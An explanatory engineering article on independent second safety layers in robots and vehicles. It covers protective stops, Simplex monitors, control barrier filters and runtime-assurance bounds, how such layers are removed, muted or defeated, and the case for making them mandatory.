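# Removing or restricting a robot's second safety layer: consequences for predictability and accountability

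## What a second safety layer is and how a machine comes to run without one

Many robots and automated vehicles have both a main controller and a second safety layer. The *main controller* decides how to do the task, and is often a learned model, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The *second safety layer* is separate and can slow, stop or override the main controller to prevent harm. A machine can run without this layer for several reasons. For example, the manufacturer may have left it out of the design, or someone may have disabled it by putting tape over a switch.

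In a warehouse robot that carries pallets, for example, the main controller plans a route to the next rack and replans when something blocks the way. Laser scanners on the chassis feed a separate safety circuit. *Field switching and Personnel detection*, a manual page from the manufacturer Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), describes how the circuit works. The scanners cover a protective field around the robot. When an obstacle wider than about 70 mm enters the field, the robot goes into a protective stop until the field has been clear for at least two seconds. The field grows with the robot's speed, bends in the direction of a turn, and is larger when the robot carries a load. A comparable robot, described in *Chapter 2* of an Omron manual, slows at the maximum allowed rate, then removes power from its motors and engages its brakes.

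A protective stop differs from an emergency stop mainly in how it ends. In Omron's *LD series main safety functions*, motor power comes back automatically about two seconds after a protective stop, but after an emergency stop someone has to press a button on the robot.

The *safety monitor* is the part of the layer that checks whether the machine is about to leave its safe limits. In this robot, it compares the scanner readings with the current protective field. The *safe state* is a condition in which the machine cannot cause the harm in question, which for this robot means standing still without power. A machine that cannot simply halt, such as a car in fast traffic, also needs a *fallback controller*, a simple, checked controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes. A *false trip* is an intervention when there was no danger, such as braking for a scrap of plastic film drifting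 across the aisle. An *interlock* is a device that prevents a hazardous action unless a stated condition holds, such as the switch on the gate of a fenced robot cell that keeps the arm still until someone closes the gate.

A safety layer is *independent* if it does not rely on the main controller's sensors, software, power or assumptions, so it can still work when that controller fails. Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute describes such a monitor in *Safety for UGVs*, its project on unmanned ground vehicles. The monitor is "completely independent of the vehicle's other systems", can slow or stop the vehicle, and can be tested on its own. *Safe-ROS* (2025), a research architecture for robots in safety-critical settings, likewise puts autonomous navigation in one system and the safety function in another.

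Commercial machines are often less strict about keeping the two layers separate. Pilz's *Safe automation of automated guided vehicle systems* advertises a safety scanner that also supplies the distance data for localisation and navigation, so the planner and the safety circuit depend on one device. A shared scanner is an obvious source of *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause disables both layers at once. Some designers want even closer contact between the layers in humanoid robots. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia said in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. That may well reduce needless stops, but it also creates a way for a fault in one to affect the other.

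Even a working safety layer protects against only some hazards. MiR warns in its *General safety precautions* that the robot may drive over people's feet and cannot reliably detect stairwells, glass walls, overhangs above the scanners or the forks of a forklift. Customers can draw forbidden zones on the robot's map, but these zones are not safety-rated, because a localisation error can take the robot into one. MiR tells customers to put up bollards or other physical barriers where the scanners cannot detect hazards.

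### The two protocols of *Autómata*

People sometimes call a robot's further safeguard its "second protocol". The phrase comes from *Autómata*, a 2014 science-fiction film by Gabe Ibáñez, in which every robot has two supposedly unalterable rules. The first protocol forbids it to harm any form of life. The second forbids it to repair or alter itself or other robots. Some robots begin to modify themselves, and a new robot they have built pushes a man off a cliff, which the first protocol would have forbidden.

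The word "second" therefore has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean another barrier against harm behind the main controller, such as an emergency stop circuit. In the film it means a rule that protects the other rules from change. The real-world equivalent is locked and versioned safety software, which only authorised people can alter, with a record of which version runs on each machine. A basic example of such a lock is the password on a robot's safety PLC (programmable logic controller), the small industrial computer that runs the stop function. According to its security advisory *PSA-007* (2021), MiR has given every robot shipped since June 2020 its own password for that computer.

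Taken literally, the film's rule is poor engineering. The roboticist Robin Murphy (2023) points out in *Automata (2014)* that self-repair makes a robot more efficient and economical by keeping it working, and that existing robots already repair themselves by swapping identical modules. She also does not accept that self-repair hints at a dangerous intelligence. The diagnostic software on NASA's Deep Space One probe, for example, used a model of the probe's components written by human designers. Her objection applies to a ban on repair, but not to a narrower ban on changing the program that sets the protective field. Such a change moves the robot's limits, whereas replacing a worn module with an identical one does not. In what follows, "second safety layer" means the barrier, and the lock on its software helps keep the barrier in place.

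### Five ways to lose a layer

Some machines have never had a complete second safety layer because nobody yet knows how to build one that an assessor would certify. Walking humanoids are the main case. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a Siemens study by Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), starts from the fact that a conventional industrial machine reaches its safe state when it loses power, but a walking biped falls over. The biped's safe state is a balanced standstill, which depends on the robot's own balancing software.

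Ding and colleagues built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid with a light curtain (a row of beams across the open side), an emergency stop and a safety PLC, all certified components. These detect an intruder and send a stop command by radio, but the robot's ordinary onboard computer, which has no safety rating, has to carry it out. The team therefore does not claim certification for the whole chain. No dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids exists yet. Mint reported that an expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) expects to publish one by mid-2028.

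Without a second safety layer, a robot still has its main controller and whatever the site puts around the machine. At one auto-parts factory, humanoid robots from the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage.

A manufacturer can drop a safety layer, or part of one, during development. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, alleges something similar in a complaint he filed in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that the suit claims the company more or less abandoned a project to add an emergency stop button to the robot system in its workplace, and removed another safety feature because someone disliked its looks. According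 to the law firm DDG's summary of the complaint, the company removed that feature without approval from the safety function. A Figure spokesperson called the allegations falsehoods and said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

A manufacturer can remove a component from a robot's design without removing the safety function it served. With Siemens' *SIMOVE Safe Velocity*, a mobile robot may no longer need separate safety-rated speed encoders, the sensors that measure how fast the wheels turn. Software instead combines readings from ordinary encoders with velocity readings from the laser scanners, which Siemens says cuts hardware costs by up to 20% in its reference configuration. By Siemens' account, the robot keeps the safety function. The measurements are arguably less independent, however, because the scanners now help measure both the robot's speed and its distance from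 people. A buyer who looks only at the finished product may be unable to tell whether a function was removed along with its component.

The operator, meaning the company or person in charge of running the machine, can switch off the second safety layer, and manufacturers often provide a switch for this. Omron's table of safety functions includes a manual bypass of personnel detection by joystick, and matches it to a clause on the bypass of protective devices in EN 1525, a European standard for driverless trucks. The table lists the emergency stop as a separate function. MiR puts a label on the steering handle of its pallet robot, shown in MiR's *Warning labels*, to warn that the protective fields are muted while someone drives with the handle. A human driver replaces the scanners during the bypass, which makes sense only if detection comes back when the driver lets go.

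A layer is **restricted** when it stays on the machine but somebody has made it act later, cover a smaller area, or slow the machine without being able to stop it. This is routine in docking, because a robot that has to drive right up to a charger or a rack would otherwise treat it as an obstacle. MiR warns that people standing beside the robot risk injury when the detection fields are muted, and requires customers to mark docking areas with tape and keep staff out of them. Clearpath Robotics, another manufacturer, reduces the fields in docking and charging areas and wants workers told so in their site training. The layer works as before everywhere else, but people inside these areas have to rely on warnings. MiR's *Light indicators and speaker* describes one such warning, in which all the signal lights flash and a sound plays while the fields are muted.

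To **bypass** a layer is to make it ineffective while the machine goes on working. Here the word covers users and intruders who do this in ways the manufacturer did not provide for. Standards bodies call it "defeat". ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013), a standard on interlocks, defined defeat as an action that disables or bypasses an interlock, so that people use the machine in a way the designer did not intend or without the necessary safety measures. The final draft of the next edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), narrows the term to reasonably foreseeable actions, by hand or with readily available objects. It lists screws, coins, keys, adhesive tape, string and wire as such objects, and also counts removing a switch with an ordinary screwdriver or wrench as defeat.

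An intruder could disable a safety function without any of these. MiR's advisory concerns robots shipped before June 2020, whose safety PLCs had default passwords. Someone with access to the robot's internal network could have used those passwords to disable the emergency stop. MiR rates the flaw as critical and tells owners of older robots to change the password. In the film's terms, a weakness in the rule against alteration could have let an intruder disable the rule against harm.

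A bypass of this sort removes the protection but leaves nearly everything else in place. *CVE-2020-10276*, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry for the same flaw, states that navigation would be unaffected, which makes the tampering hard to detect before an incident. The scanners would still be on the chassis, and the robot would still drive around obstacles. Its *safety case*, the documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, would still describe the robot with its protection working.

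### Predictability, accountability and three views

From here on, *predictability* means how far one can state, before the machine runs, the limits its behaviour will not cross, even if one cannot foretell each movement. The Wall Street Journal story contrasts "deterministic" industrial robots, which follow fixed rules to a constant result, with "probabilistic" humanoids, whose AI works on statistical likelihoods. A probabilistic machine can still be predictable in this sense if something else enforces its limits. For example, one can know that the warehouse robot should stop for a person in its protective field without knowing which aisle it will choose.

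Engineers can quantify that expectation. Omron gives its laser-based personnel detection a probability of dangerous failure of 6.33 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 1.6 million hours of operation. The figure covers failures of the safety function, but not feet, glass walls or other objects that a working scanner fails to detect. Ding and colleagues have no such figure for the part of a humanoid that has to carry out a stop.

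*Accountability* is the extent to which one can establish what happened, identify who had the duty to prevent it, and make them answer for it. The evidence available depends on how the layer was lost. If a manufacturer designed the layer out or restricted it, there should be a record of who made that decision. If someone bypassed it with a joystick, that person can be identified, provided that the machine kept a log. If someone taped over a switch, it may be impossible to tell who did it. Accountability therefore depends heavily on records. Gruendel's suit alleges that Figure had no formal incident-reporting system when he arrived. If so, an investigator would have struggled to establish what had happened, let alone who had the duty to prevent it.

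There are three competing views on what to do about such layers. One is that an independent layer should be mandatory, because engineers can test its limits without understanding the main controller. Another is that safety depends on the whole system, including floors, barriers, procedures and trained people, so adding or removing one layer does little by itself to determine how safe the system is. The third is that designers should sometimes limit or remove the layer, either because its intervention is itself dangerous, as when a humanoid loses power and falls on someone, or because it is too crude. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) finds the second fault in scanner zones that halt a warehouse robot for anyone who approaches, whether or not that person has noticed the robot.

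## How an independent safety layer works and what it can guarantee

How firmly an independent safety layer can limit a machine's behaviour depends on its sensors and brakes, and on whether every motor command must pass through the layer.

### Interlocks and safety-rated stops

The simplest layers contain almost no software. A switch on the gate of a fenced robot cell closes its contacts when the gate shuts. Current through those contacts energises a safety relay, which keeps the contactors closed. These are the heavy switches that feed the motors. When someone opens the gate, the current stops, the relay releases the contactors and the motors lose power. Springs then clamp the brakes, which need power to stay open. The robot can restart only after someone has closed the gate and pressed a reset button.

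Because the circuit needs current to permit motion, a broken wire stops the robot just as an open gate does. Designers usually duplicate the contacts and the contactors so that one welded contact cannot keep the motors running. The main controller plays no part in this, and no command it sends can turn motors that have no power.

Where there is no fence, a laser scanner and a safety PLC replace the switch and the relay. Engineers call the resulting stop "safety-rated" when they can quantify how often the whole chain from sensor to brake fails dangerously. For Omron's robot, the figure is one dangerous failure in about 1.6 million hours. Cutting the power at once would leave only the mechanical brakes to stop a fast, heavy robot, so many robots, including Omron's, slow down under motor control and lose power only at a standstill. The safety circuit must then check that the robot is slowing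 and cut the power early if it is not.

A gate switch detects only whether the gate is open or closed, so it stops the arm even when a technician steps in to pick up a screw three metres from the arm. A plant manager will count that stop as lost production. Layers with more software can wait until the danger is closer, but they need a model of how the machine moves.

### The Simplex architecture

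The *Simplex architecture* combines a main controller, a fallback controller, a safety monitor and a rule for switching between the two controllers. Engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). The monitor checks the machine's state many times a second, and when the state comes too close to a limit, the fallback controller takes over until the danger has passed.

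What counts as "too close" depends on the fallback controller, which can bring the machine back to safety from some states but not from others. Control engineers call the states from which it can recover the fallback controller's *region of attraction*. The switch has to happen while the machine is still inside that region. The region depends only on the machine and the fallback controller, so engineers can work it out without knowing anything about the main controller.

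Nesti and colleagues applied the rule to a pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to keep balanced upright. The pendulum's state consists of two angles and two rates of turning. Every two milliseconds, the monitor computes an "instability index", xᵀPx, where x is the list of those four numbers, measured from perfect balance, and P is a table of fixed weights derived from the pendulum's equations. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. When it reaches 1, the fallback controller takes over from the neural network. The network regains control only when the index has dropped below 0.1, because a single threshold for both switches could make the two controllers alternate rapidly. The monitor also checks that the network's latest output is recent, so that an old command doesn't keep controlling the arm if the network hangs.

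Some machines are too complicated for such equations, so for a four-wheeled rover the same team defined three zones around the vehicle. In the outer zone the fallback controller caps the speed at 1.5 m/s, in the middle zone it caps the speed at 1 m/s, and in the inner zone it stops the rover until a human operator acknowledges the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the stop command followed within one 100-millisecond sensing period. In another run, to imitate a cyber-attack, the team doubled the speeds the neural network could command. The caps took effect in the bends, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

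The pendulum's monitor checks only the present state, so one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the region before the next check. Its designers acknowledge this gap but left out a prediction step to save computing time and because the problem never occurred in their experiments.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, put that prediction into a wheeled robot meant for parcel delivery, which has to stay within 1 m of its path. Every 50 milliseconds, the robot goes through these steps:

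1. The main controller proposes a speed and a rate of turn.
2. The monitor predicts where the robot would be if it followed that command for a set time, the *prediction horizon*.
3. The monitor checks whether at least one of its fallback controllers could recover from the predicted position, given how sharply the path bends there.
4. If one could, the command goes to the motors and the monitor stores the name of that fallback controller. If none could, the fallback controller stored last takes over.
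5. The main controller gets the robot back once it is close to the path again.

The hard mathematics is done before the robot drives, and for one fallback controller it took about 100 minutes on a laptop. During driving, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, over 81,749 decisions.

The tests show how much the proof's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, a horizon of a single 50-millisecond step was enough to keep the robot within the 1 m limit. The team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in over 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. With the same horizon, the physical robot strayed by as much as 11.44 m. The equations had left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. With a horizon of half a second, the robot still broke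 the limit three times, always in runs that combined two fallback controllers. At three-quarters of a second, it never strayed more than 0.68 m. The team had to find that margin by experiment, and says that future work should build the missing physics into the proof. It also tested the layer on a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, but in only three runs on an urban track. With a horizon of 0.6 seconds, the largest deviation was 0.41 m.

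In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image recognition. Their proposal is a research agenda, and no one has yet built a machine that follows it.

### Safety filters

A Simplex monitor either accepts the main controller's command or replaces it outright, whereas a *safety filter* changes an unsafe command as little as possible. Safety filters usually use a *control barrier function*, h(x), which measures the machine's safety margin in state x. It is positive while the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it.

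The filter needs a model of the machine's motion. In the standard form, the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f(x) is the change that would happen without any command, and g(x) gives the command's effect. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under command u, where ∇h(x) is the margin's sensitivity to each part of the state. On the right, α is a positive constant that sets how quickly the margin may shrink. Almost any command passes far from the limit, where h(x) is large, but at the limit h(x) is zero and only commands that do not reduce the margin pass. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the main controller's proposal, so a proposal that already satisfies the condition goes through unchanged.

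For example, a robot driving towards a wall must stay at least 0.5 m away from it. Its margin is its distance from the wall minus 0.5 m, and its speed is the rate at which the margin shrinks, so the condition limits its speed to α times the margin. With α at 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 2.5 m from the wall and 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m away. If the main controller commands 2 m/s at 1.5 m, the filter reduces the command to 1 m/s.

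α has to suit the robot's brakes. With α at 1 per second, the filter never requires the robot to slow by more than 2 m/s². With α at 2 per second, the robot could keep its full 2 m/s until 1.5 m from the wall, but would then have to slow at 4 m/s². If its brakes can slow it at only 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop and will overrun the limit, even though the inequality held until it had to brake.

Jäger and colleagues list this among several difficulties with filters. Actuator limits or conflicting constraints can leave the filter with no permitted command. Near the limit, small fluctuations can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. For many machines, it is also hard to guarantee that the search for the nearest safe command will finish within a set time. Jäger and colleagues gave these difficulties as their reasons for choosing Simplex, so they had a motive to emphasize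 them, but none is specific to their robot.

### How far away the monitor must act

The braking calculation matters just as much for an ordinary stop. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Its safety layer takes 0.1 seconds to react, and a person is walking straight towards it at 1.6 m/s. The monitor has to trigger the stop while the gap is still large enough for three movements:

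- During the reaction time, the robot covers 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m.
- While braking, it covers 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 m, which takes 2 ÷ 2 = 1 second.
- Over those 1.1 seconds, the person covers 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 m.

The total is 2.96 m. In general, for robot speed v, reaction time t, braking rate a and walking speed w, the distance is

S = vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a)

An engineer would add margins for measurement error in the scanner and for an outstretched arm.

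If a software update slows the reaction to 0.18 seconds, the robot covers 0.36 m before it starts to brake, and the person covers 1.6 × 1.18 = 1.89 m before it stops. The distance needed rises to about 3.25 m, 29 cm more than before the 80-millisecond delay. If nobody enlarges the protective field to match, the robot will still be moving at about 0.33 m/s when it meets the person. It would pass a casual test, because it detects the person, brakes and nearly stops in time.

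The floor matters even more. If oil or dust halves the braking rate to 1 m/s², the distance at the original reaction time becomes 5.56 m. Nesti and colleagues set their rover's zones by experiment because its wheels slid on the corridor floor.

The same formula also gives the maximum speed for a given detection range. If the scanner can reliably detect a person only within 2 m, the robot in the example has to stay below about 1.46 m/s. The formula doesn't include how the main controller chooses its route, so a new navigation model changes the result only if it changes the robot's top speed or slows the safety layer's reaction.

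### A bound that holds for any main controller

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines exactly when a safety guarantee still holds after the main controller is changed. The preprint is an early draft containing only theory, with no tests on robots.

In this model, the monitor uses its own sensor data at each step to compute a set of commands that it certifies as *viable*. A command is viable if it keeps the machine within its limits and leaves the fallback controller able to take over afterwards. Under the **no-bypass rule**, the machine carries out the main controller's command if it is in the certified set and otherwise switches to the fallback controller. The main controller must have no other route to the motors.

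The main controller must also have no way to loosen the check. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that waives certification when the main controller reports high confidence. A controller that always reported high confidence would then never be checked, even though every command still passed through the layer.

Under this rule, imagine the worst possible main controller, one that knows the machine's true state and every mistake the monitor has made. It can get an unsafe command through only if the certified set contains one. The probability that it does so therefore equals the probability that the monitor has put at least one unsafe command in the set. Adding up the risks over a whole run gives

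probability of a violation ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

- Γ is the probability that the machine's true state ever falls outside the range of states that the monitor considers possible. For example, a person may be closer than the scanner's error margin allows.
- εₜ is the probability that, at step t, the monitor certifies a command that would be unsafe in some state within that range.
- η is the probability that the design-time proof fails, for instance because the brakes turn out weaker than the designers assumed.

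If the monitor uses a fixed calculation that always excludes unsafe commands, every εₜ is zero. With Γ at 1 in 1,000 and η at 1 in 10,000, the machine would then break its limits in at most 1.1 of every 1,000 runs. This bound holds for any main controller, even if someone swaps it halfway through a run, though a poor controller would make the machine fall back more often and do less work.

Wan and colleagues treat the older designs as special cases. If a Simplex monitor knows the state exactly and follows a fixed rule, only η remains. The commands a safety filter permits form a certified set, provided that the state and the model are correct.

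The theorem does not show how to make Γ or η small, which is most of the work. In the parcel robot's case, the missing wheel slip would count towards η, and it was enough to cause an 11 m excursion despite a proven 1 m limit.

### Why checking one proposal at a time fails

Many planners generate several candidate commands and use the first that passes a safety test. Wan and colleagues show that if a supervisor tests each candidate as it arrives, using a test that wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5% of the time, that 5% error rate does not hold for the machine as a whole.

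Suppose every candidate command is unsafe and the test rejects each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The test rejects all of the first ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the probability that an unsafe command gets through is about 0.40 within ten tries and 0.92 within fifty. This can happen even if the planner wasn't designed to defeat the test, because it normally tries again after a rejection.

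The risk after repeated tries depends on how the test's errors are related. If the test makes the same mistake on every candidate or on none, the risk stays at 5%. If no two mistakes ever occur together, the risk reaches its maximum, which is 50% after ten tries and 100% after twenty. An engineer who does not know which case applies cannot assume that the robot's overall risk is 5%.

One remedy is to certify the whole set of commands at once, so that the stated error is the chance that at least one command in the set is unsafe. For example, once the monitor has calculated a safe speed limit of 1.46 m/s, the main controller can propose 3 m/s fifty times without making approval any more likely.

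### When the sensors cannot tell safe from unsafe

The bound is worth something only if the monitor can keep its errors small while still letting the machine work. Wan and colleagues prove that poor sensing can make this impossible. Take two situations that look similar to the sensors, and a command that is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Then

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the highest probability that the layer certifies unsafe commands in the dangerous situation, and β is the highest probability that it withholds the command in the safe one. δ measures how much the sensor data differ between the two situations. It is 0 if the data are statistically identical and 1 if the situation can always be identified from the data.

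MiR's warning about glass walls illustrates this. Suppose a scanner returns the same readings from an open doorway and from one with a glass door across it, so that δ is 0. A layer that lets the robot drive into the glass at most 1% of the time must then also stop it at 99% or more of open doorways. This makes the layer useless in practice, but relaxing it enough to be useful would let the robot hit the glass too often. If a better sensor raises δ to 0.9, the layer must still stop the robot at 9% or more of open doorways. Taking more readings helps only if the glass affects them, and no algorithm can overcome the inequality.

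Some measures avoid the dilemma without solving it. The site can put a bollard in front of the glass so that the robot never reaches the doorway. The robot can choose a command that is safe in both cases, such as turning down another aisle. If neither option is available, the robot can hand over to its fallback controller, which helps only if that controller is safe. The warehouse robot's fallback is usually to stand still, but stopping is dangerous for some machines.

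### Two prototypes

*Safe-ROS* describes a safety system that a small team at the University of Manchester fitted to a four-wheeled inspection robot intended for nuclear sites. Its only rule is to stop the robot at once when an obstacle is within 5 cm. A short program reads the laser scanner and sends a stop signal if any reading falls below that distance. A second program, between the navigation system and the motors, normally passes velocity commands through, but after a stop signal it replaces them with zero until the way is clear.

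The team used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to prove that whenever the safety program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also proved that a simplified model of the intercepting software lets only zero velocity through after a stop signal. The layer intervened often in a simulated waste store, so the team adjusted the route planner. In laboratory tests, people moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time.

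The proofs cover less than the tests might suggest. They use "eventually" without a time limit because the model checker could not handle one. With the brakes and reaction time in the warehouse example, a robot 5 cm from a stationary object can stop in time only if it is moving slower than about 0.29 m/s, so a proof without timing cannot show that 5 cm is enough. The navigation and safety systems also shared a scanner and a computer, whose operating system nobody had formally verified. The developers intend to separate the two systems in a final version. They add that stopping does not always make a robot safe, because it may stop beside a hazard.

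By contrast, a prototype for cars deliberately gives up some separation. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier design whose safety layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and simple geometry. That layer brakes for anything the main controller has missed, but it cannot tell whether an obstacle is in the car's lane, so it also stops for objects beside the road. The new design lets the safety layer use lane markings found by the learned model. The layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's lane, eases off the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores the rest.

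Safety engineers normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified output of this kind. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the borrowed function neither feeds into the supervised function nor draws on it. Lane detection meets this condition because the obstacle detector does not use its output. A shared step that prepares images for the obstacle detector would not, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the safety layer.

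A driving-simulator experiment tested the idea with ten runs for each arrangement, using a main controller deliberately made unable to detect a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed every time with the main controller alone and never crashed with either safety layer. When the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, there were no crashes in any arrangement, but the car finished its route in only one of ten runs with the older layer, compared with seven with the new one.

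The new layer can also send obstacle positions back to the planner, which gets one chance to find another route before the brakes come on. In a separate simulator, the car finished 29 of 39 runs this way. Wan and colleagues warn about this kind of retry, but it does no harm here because Bansal and colleagues assume a check that never passes an unsafe command.

The new design adds risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Bansal and colleagues call this added risk marginal, but their formula does not guarantee that. Suppose a lane fault alone causes a failure 20% of the time, an undetected obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. With both faults present, the failure probability is 92% without a safety layer, 20% with the older layer and 56% with the new one. If every lane fault misled the new layer, it would be no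 better in this case than having none. In the tests, one neural network performed both functions using the same camera and scanner. The experiments also assumed correct lane detection, working sensors, stationary obstacles, daylight and no traffic. They support the claim that shared information reduces false trips, but provide little evidence of how often the two functions would fail together on a road.

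### What each kind of removal breaks

The losses of protection described earlier all weaken the guarantee, but at different points, so they can be sorted by the terms in Wan and colleagues' bound.

| How the machine loses protection | What no longer holds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can certify a fallback, as with walking humanoids | The design-time proof | η has no known value |
| A developer drops the emergency stop | The design-time proof, if it relied on that stop | The monitor may detect danger with no way to end it |
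| An operator mutes detection and drives by joystick | The no-bypass rule | Safety depends on the driver |
| A site shrinks the protective field for docking | The soundness of the certified set | The layer approves commands that are unsafe if someone is standing there |
| Someone tapes a gate switch shut | The monitor's estimate of the state | The layer works correctly on false information |
| An intruder disables the stop function | The no-bypass rule | The main controller's commands reach the motors unchecked |
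| A designer replaces separate speed sensors with readings from the scanner | Possibly the estimate of the state | One scanner fault can corrupt both speed and distance |

Some failed assumptions are also harder to notice than others. With a taped switch, the relay still receives its normal current and can pass every self-test. A slower reaction time is even harder to notice because nobody has removed anything. In the warehouse example, the protective field is still its approved size, but it is now 29 cm too small for the slower reaction time.

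Even a bypass that is open only 2% of the time makes safety depend on the main controller's quality again, which the safety layer was meant to prevent. Wan and colleagues show that if the main controller can reach the motors directly with some probability, the risk is at least that probability multiplied by the rate at which the controller issues unsafe commands. The theory sets no upper limit on that rate.

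A machine without its safety layer will not necessarily hurt someone. Wan and colleagues note that a command without a certificate may be harmless, and a good main controller may stay within safe limits for years. But without the layer, anyone who wants to state those limits in advance has to study the main controller itself, and repeat the study whenever its software changes.

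## The case for requiring an independent layer

Safety engineers who want an independent layer on every hazardous machine argue that nobody can test a complex controller enough to trust it, whereas engineers can check a simple layer thoroughly. With the layer in place, the manufacturer should also be able to update the controller without redoing the whole safety case. Much of this technical argument comes from the computer scientist Lui Sha and the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman. The argument for making the layer compulsory rests more on what happened when a maker of radiation machines was free to leave it out.

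### Why testing is not enough

If a machine fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without such a failure is e^(−λt), the standard reliability function in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs to run the machine for about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure, because that is when the probability falls to 5%.

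A navigation model would have to drive for about 4.7 million hours without a dangerous failure to show, by driving alone, that it is as dependable as Omron's personnel detection, which has 6.33 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Running day and night, one robot would need 540 years, and a hundred robots would need more than five. If the developers retrained the model in the third year, they would have a different program and, strictly speaking, would have to start again.

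The test conditions also have to match real use. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it feasible to demonstrate failure rates down to about one in 10,000 occasions this way, but only if each kind of situation comes up as often in testing as in operation. Testers of a warehouse robot, for example, would need to know how often people step out from behind a rack. Engineers can calculate the safety layer's failure rate more directly by combining the known failure rates of its parts, because the layer has few parts and each does a simple job.

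### Using simplicity to control complexity

Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that having several different versions of the same function makes software robust. He proposed "using simplicity to control complexity", the idea behind the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

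Sorting a list is a small example. Suppose a programmer can prove that bubble sort, a slow and simple method, works correctly, but cannot prove the same of the faster quicksort. The program can run quicksort first and pass the result to bubble sort. If quicksort worked, bubble sort goes through the list once, finds nothing to swap and stops. If quicksort failed, bubble sort puts the list in order, which takes longer. The output is in order either way, without any proof about quicksort. The proof for bubble sort covers only the order, however, so if quicksort loses an item, bubble sort will return an ordered list with that item missing.

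Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, and a self-driving car project at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, relies on this. The main controller analyses the scene and chooses the next step, and a separate certifier checks that choice. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the certifier, the sensor hardware and the low-level controls as a "small trusted base", so that safety depends on them and not on the rest of the software. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) also addresses safety in autonomous vehicles, whose open-source software relies heavily on neural networks.

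Cars are a harder case than sorting because the checker needs to perceive the road. MIT CSAIL wants to give the checker perception as sophisticated as the main controller's, but it is an open question how small the trusted base can then remain.

### The doer and the checker

Koopman calls the main controller the "doer" and the safety layer the "checker". The doer can be as complex as its developers like, as long as the checker can stop anything unsafe it attempts. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes how developers lose this benefit without noticing.

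One common mistake is to let the doer overrule the checker. A simple checker has to be conservative, so it might keep a wide margin around every obstacle and block a vehicle from entering an alley only slightly wider than the vehicle. Developers who find this too restrictive may add a signal that lets the planner override the checker. A faulty planner can then drive the vehicle into the wall. The safe alternative is a more capable checker, but it costs more to develop because its extra software needs the same rigorous engineering as the rest of the layer.

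Developers may also rely on the doer to reveal its own faults. Many designs use a "heartbeat", a signal that the main computer sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A timer can keep producing the heartbeat even when much of the driving software has crashed or is producing meaningless output.

Littlewood and Rushby describe an airliner with a similar weakness. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the computer that controlled fuel transfers between tanks could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The investigators recommended changing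 the logic so that the independent alarm would always get through.

Koopman, Kane and Black propose looking for such weaknesses by imagining that the doer is malicious, knows every detail of the design and tries to do as much harm as it can. If it could succeed, the doer is relevant to safety, and its developers must build it as rigorously as the checker. Wan and colleagues made the same assumption when they proved that their guarantee holds for any main controller.

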